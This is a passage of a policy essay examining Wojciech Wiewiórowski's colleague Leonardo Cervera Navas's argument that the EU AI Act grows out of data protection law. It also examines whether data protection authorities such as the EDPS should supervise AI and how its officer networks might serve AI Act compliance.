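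The legislators did not include EU institutions in the exceptions to the AI Office's competence. But those exceptions do cover law enforcement, border management and certain other high-risk uses, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The omission should therefore matter little for most of the Frontex and Europol systems that worry the EDPS most.

It matters more for ordinary office assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. If the EDPS ordered an institution to stop using one, the supplier could argue that only the AI Office had the power to intervene. The argument would be weak, because a recital keeps these systems under the EDPS, but the EDPS might have to defend its competence in court before anyone considered what was wrong with the assistant.

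## His case for building AI governance on data protection

Cervera Navas has argued in papers, talks and blog posts since 2023 that Europe's AI rules grew out of its data protection rules. He makes three claims: that the AI Act continues the work of data protection law, that an authority in charge of both laws gains from the overlap, and that Europe's rules can serve as a model abroad. Each claim needs different evidence, and he has supported some better than others.

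### The argument from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Cervera Navas chaired an EDPS event on explainable AI, meaning systems that can give reasons for their results. In his blog post about it, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence needs Human Intelligence*, he wrote that even clever people become vulnerable when they face powerful AI systems. As a remedy, he wanted developers to design AI on a principle from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under that principle, set out in Recital 4, data processing should serve humankind.

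Cervera Navas (2023) gave the fullest version of his argument that October, in a Spanish-language paper for the Rafael del Pino Foundation in Madrid. The paper, *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial representar una amenaza para las instituciones*, is about whether AI can threaten the institutions of a democratic state under the rule of law.

His reasoning starts with the huge amounts of data that companies and governments have collected, which AI lets them reuse for purposes far from the original one. An algorithm can predict people's political opinions from their taste in music or books, and a campaign can then use the predictions to manipulate some voters and shut others out of the debate. Since this kind of AI uses personal data, the GDPR already offers some protection. Organisations must tell people how their data is used, and people can complain.

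He wanted the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating, to go further. He asked for bans on remote biometric identification in public places and on emotion recognition, and for labels on AI-generated content. He also broadened "data protection by design", the principle that developers should build safeguards in from the start, into "human dignity by design".

In the paper, Cervera Navas rejected "technophobia" and listed AI's benefits in healthcare, transport and public services, but he also rejected the idea that people must give up their privacy to enjoy them. He wrote that supervision would be expensive, like aviation safety, which airlines accept as a condition of being in business. He thought AI companies should share the cost with taxpayers, though the EDPS itself still depends on the EU budget.

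The claim about a single authority appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2024), IViR's announcement of a lecture by Cervera Navas at the University of Amsterdam on 18 October 2024. It describes the EDPS as competent for both the GDPR and the AI Act, and as exploring "synergies" between them, although the EDPS actually enforces Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions. The organisers may have written the text, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his own articles.

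In May 2025, Cervera Navas spoke in A Coruña, in north-west Spain, at the congress of APEP, the Spanish association of privacy professionals. According to APEP's press release, *A Coruña acoge el mayor evento de privacidad en España* (2025), he said the EU had taken the right path with the GDPR and the AI Act, given how fast technology was advancing. The release gives none of his reasons.

In his Europe Day post of May 2026, Cervera Navas argued that the "big idea" of sharing control over coal and steel led to the European Union, and that the idea of data protection led to the creation of the EDPS in 2004 and the adoption of the GDPR in 2016. In his account, the AI Act came next, "building on the lessons learnt from the GDPR". Digital Watch's headline, *EDPS frames safe AI as Europe's next big idea*, attributed the argument to the EDPS, although Cervera Navas had signed the post himself.

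### The risks he names

| Text | Risks |
|---|---|
| Post on explainable AI, 2023 | Opaque decisions about people, for example in recruitment and healthcare; explanations that reveal personal data |
| Madrid paper, 2023 | Disinformation, political profiling, foreign interference, state surveillance, biometric identification in public |
| AI plan, 2024 | Exploitation of vulnerable people, bias, biometric categorisation, facial recognition, emotion recognition |
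| Europe Day post, 2026 | Unacceptable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |

Most of these risks come from people who misuse AI or use it carelessly. In the Madrid paper, Cervera Navas also imagines an intelligence that burns like the fire Prometheus stole from the gods, predicts that machines making autonomous decisions will soon help to govern society, and calls for democratic control of AI. But the dangers he then describes come from political parties, foreign powers and governments.

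He does not discuss AI systems that escape human control or cause a catastrophe in any of these texts. This does not show that he dismisses such risks. He was writing about democracy, public administration and European history, and the AI Office is responsible for the general-purpose models that feature most in debates about loss of control.

In November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers argued that traditional guard rails were no longer enough for the next phase of AI, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). They called for stronger testing and oversight of AI uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

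### A shared purpose and a different kind of law

There is good evidence that the AI Act continues the purpose of data protection law. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, and data protection authorities were already regulating AI before it existed. Cervera Navas's view also has other support within the EDPS. According to another post on the EDPS blog, the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws "each rely on the foundation" of the GDPR. However, a blog post is not a formal position, and Cervera Navas also credits other sources, including the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019.

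The AI Act takes its legal mechanisms from product safety law. As the EDPS explains in the Compass, the Act builds on the EU's general framework for product rules and treats AI systems as "products". When an institution uses a tool to rank job applicants, the main questions under data protection law are whether the institution has a lawful reason to use the applicants' data, has told them about it and keeps no more than it needs. An institution could do all of this and still use a tool that ranks people badly. Under the AI Act, an inspector would look at how the developer tested the tool, documented it and dealt with its risks.

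On 24 May 2024, two days after Cervera Navas published the AI plan, Wiewiórowski insisted at a Brussels privacy conference that data protection and privacy "will not merge" into AI. In his speech, *Devising a trajectory towards a just and fair future* (2024), he called the AI Act internal market legislation, "qualitatively and completely different" from a tool for protecting fundamental rights. He feared that confusing the two fields could mean the end of data protection as a right.

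The two officials were partly talking about different things, since Cervera Navas was explaining where AI rules came from and Wiewiórowski was worried about what they might do to data protection. But they do seem to disagree about the AI Act itself. Wiewiórowski said it contained no "serious answers" on how to protect fundamental rights, while Cervera Navas, in his Europe Day post, praised its binding requirements to protect them.

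By March 2026 Wiewiórowski was defending the EDPS's older mandate on the ground that the AI Act applies "without prejudice" to data protection law, so the EDPS can supervise the same system under both. Two years earlier he had complained that laws making the same promise about the GDPR could turn it into a "dead branch" by adding exception after exception.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR overlap. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, lists transparency, impact assessments and bias detection among the topics. Institutions need the guidance on bias detection, for example, because to find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts especially tightly.

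Cervera Navas is therefore right about the purpose the two laws share, but the EDPS can learn little from it about how to do its new job. According to the EDPS, that job requires expertise beyond data protection, in product safety and compliance. The Compass lists personal data protection as only one of the fields in which the EDPS must build capacity under Article 70(3) of the AI Act, alongside AI technology, data computing, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and technical standards.

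### Whether data protection authorities should supervise AI

The AI Act put the EDPS in charge of supervising AI in the EU institutions but left most choices of national supervisors to member states. Many early commentators took the EDPS's appointment as a hint that member states should choose their data protection authorities. On 16 July 2024 the EDPB openly asked for this. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, summarised the request in *AI Act: Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*.

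The EDPB wanted its members to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. It also recommended that they supervise other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights, particularly where personal data is involved, and act as the single point of contact for the public. It argued that they already had experience of AI's effects on fundamental rights, and that using the same authority for the AI Act and data protection law would improve coordination between the two. Its deputy chair, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, also pointed to their complete independence, as heise online (2024) reported in *AI Act: EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation*.

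The authorities were asking for more power for themselves, but their claim to experience has held up. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its AI-related work increased significantly between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI. This shows that a data protection authority can know the AI market well, but not that it can test whether a product works safely, which takes a different skill.

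The argument from independence is strong where the state uses AI on people who can hardly refuse, for example at a border. The legislators largely accepted it for such uses, so the dispute is mostly about other uses of AI.

In Germany, opponents preferred the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, and later a separate federal authority for digital matters. According to heise online, they argued that only this would ensure "uniform supervisory density". Germany divides data protection between federal and state authorities, so a company could face a strict regulator in one state and an overstretched one in another, which a single national agency would avoid.

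Another objection is the size of the market. Wiewiórowski told members of Parliament that this was the main reason member states chose differently, although several did appoint their data protection authorities. A national supervisor may have to deal with AI in machinery or toys, where personal data can be a minor issue and a product safety inspector's training is more useful.

Companies also worry that an authority whose main task is to protect a right will be too cautious. According to APEP, Cecilia Álvarez of Meta said at the A Coruña congress that regulators should also promote innovation. The concern is reasonable, even though Meta would benefit from lenient supervision. An authority that is criticized only for harm has little reason to approve a useful but unfamiliar system. The EDPS has at least anticipated this concern by promising a "pro-innovation approach" in the Compass.

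These objections are weaker against the EDPS than against national authorities. The EDPS is a single supervisor, so it has no regional differences to reconcile, and the EU institutions mostly use AI for administration, recruitment, borders and policing, where personal data is almost always involved. It has also audited large databases such as the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, as Wiewiórowski noted in the annual report for 2025. Understanding those databases helps inspectors supervise AI that uses them.

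Holding both mandates also gives the EDPS more ways to act. Data protection law covers systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as an office chatbot that handles personal data. It also already applies, so if a recruitment tool treats applicants' data unfairly in 2026, the EDPS can intervene without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk requirements to take effect.

The "synergies" in the Amsterdam announcement are limited, though, because the EDPS's AI and data protection staff are kept separate and so cannot share everything they know.

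General guidance is easier to share. *Shaping data protection priorities* (Cervera Navas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EDPS's Technology and Privacy Unit told data protection officers about a new checklist on human intervention in automated systems. The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an institution could reuse much of that work.

Cervera Navas's claim about a single authority is therefore plausible for the EU institutions, but it would not settle the argument in Germany or any other member state. The EDPS has not yet supervised a system under the high-risk requirements, so nobody can compare its results with those of a specialist AI regulator.

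### The data protection officers' network as a model

The network of AI Act correspondents is the clearest case of the EDPS applying a data protection practice to AI. The data protection officers' network normally meets the EDPS twice a year. According to a post by Cervera Navas on the EDPS blog, when it held its 50th meeting in June 2022 it had 70 members, whose purpose was to help the institutions comply with the law and work together.

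The older network was discussing AI before the new one existed. According to the agenda of its 54th meeting (EDPS, 2024), Cervera Navas led an exchange of views that June on subjects including the AI Act. An AI analyst from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, presented its recommendations on developing AI systems. The officers also held a workshop on AI in data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks of a particular way of handling personal data.

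Cervera Navas's description of the 58th meeting, in June 2026, shows what a mature network can do. The officers worked in small groups to test a draft template for impact assessments on a case study. The data protection officer of CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, reviewed the agency's 2024 data breach with colleagues from other institutions. The EDPS also introduced a tracker so that issues from one meeting would come up again at the next.

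AI Act correspondents could copy all of this. An institution whose recruitment tool had gone wrong could explain what it missed, and others could check their own tools for the same problem. But people share mistakes more readily when they trust one another and their managers cannot easily punish them for it. Data protection officers have had two decades to build that trust and are legally protected against dismissal, while the correspondents have neither.

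The two networks could also interfere with each other, because both now deal with AI risk and impact assessments. Parisini (2025) stated in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* that a correspondent's role should not affect the data protection officer's legal duties. An institution buying a recruitment tool, for example, will need both to review it. A joint assessment with separate conclusions would save work and keep clear who is responsible for what.

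### Europe as a model abroad

Cervera Navas has been most ambitious about Europe's influence. In the Madrid paper, he hoped that Europe could export its answers to AI through the "Brussels effect", as it had with the GDPR. EU rules spread this way when global companies follow them everywhere or other governments copy them. In the AI plan, he wrote that the world was watching Europe "again as a role model". He also made the more modest claim there that the EU institutions could set an example for European countries in how to use AI.

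By 2026 Cervera Navas was putting more weight on cooperation. In his Europe Day post, he wrote that the EU was "not alone" and listed the EDPS's international work. The EDPS belongs to a global network of AI supervisors led by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It also helps the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, to develop HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He added that the EDPS follows discussions at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

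In the Compass, the EDPS explains that this work is useful because contact with other supervisors and researchers can alert it early to new technologies and legal problems. According to the EDPS blog, it also launched a collaboration in late 2026 with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI that combines philosophical research with AI supervision. These are sensible ways for a small authority to learn, but they do not show that other countries are following Europe. An authority can join a network without influencing it, and Cervera Navas names no country that has modelled its law on the AI Act.

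Postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements has made the claim harder to defend. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the delay on 7 May 2026. Wiewiórowski told reporters that he "cannot be happy" about it but accepted that the law needed some changes, according to Eunews' *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2026). Other governments can copy the Act's text today, but Europe will have no experience of enforcing its main requirements for them to learn from until at least December 2027.

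The more modest version of his claim is easier to test. A national ministry could repeat the EDPS's mapping of AI systems or set up a network of correspondents without a new law.
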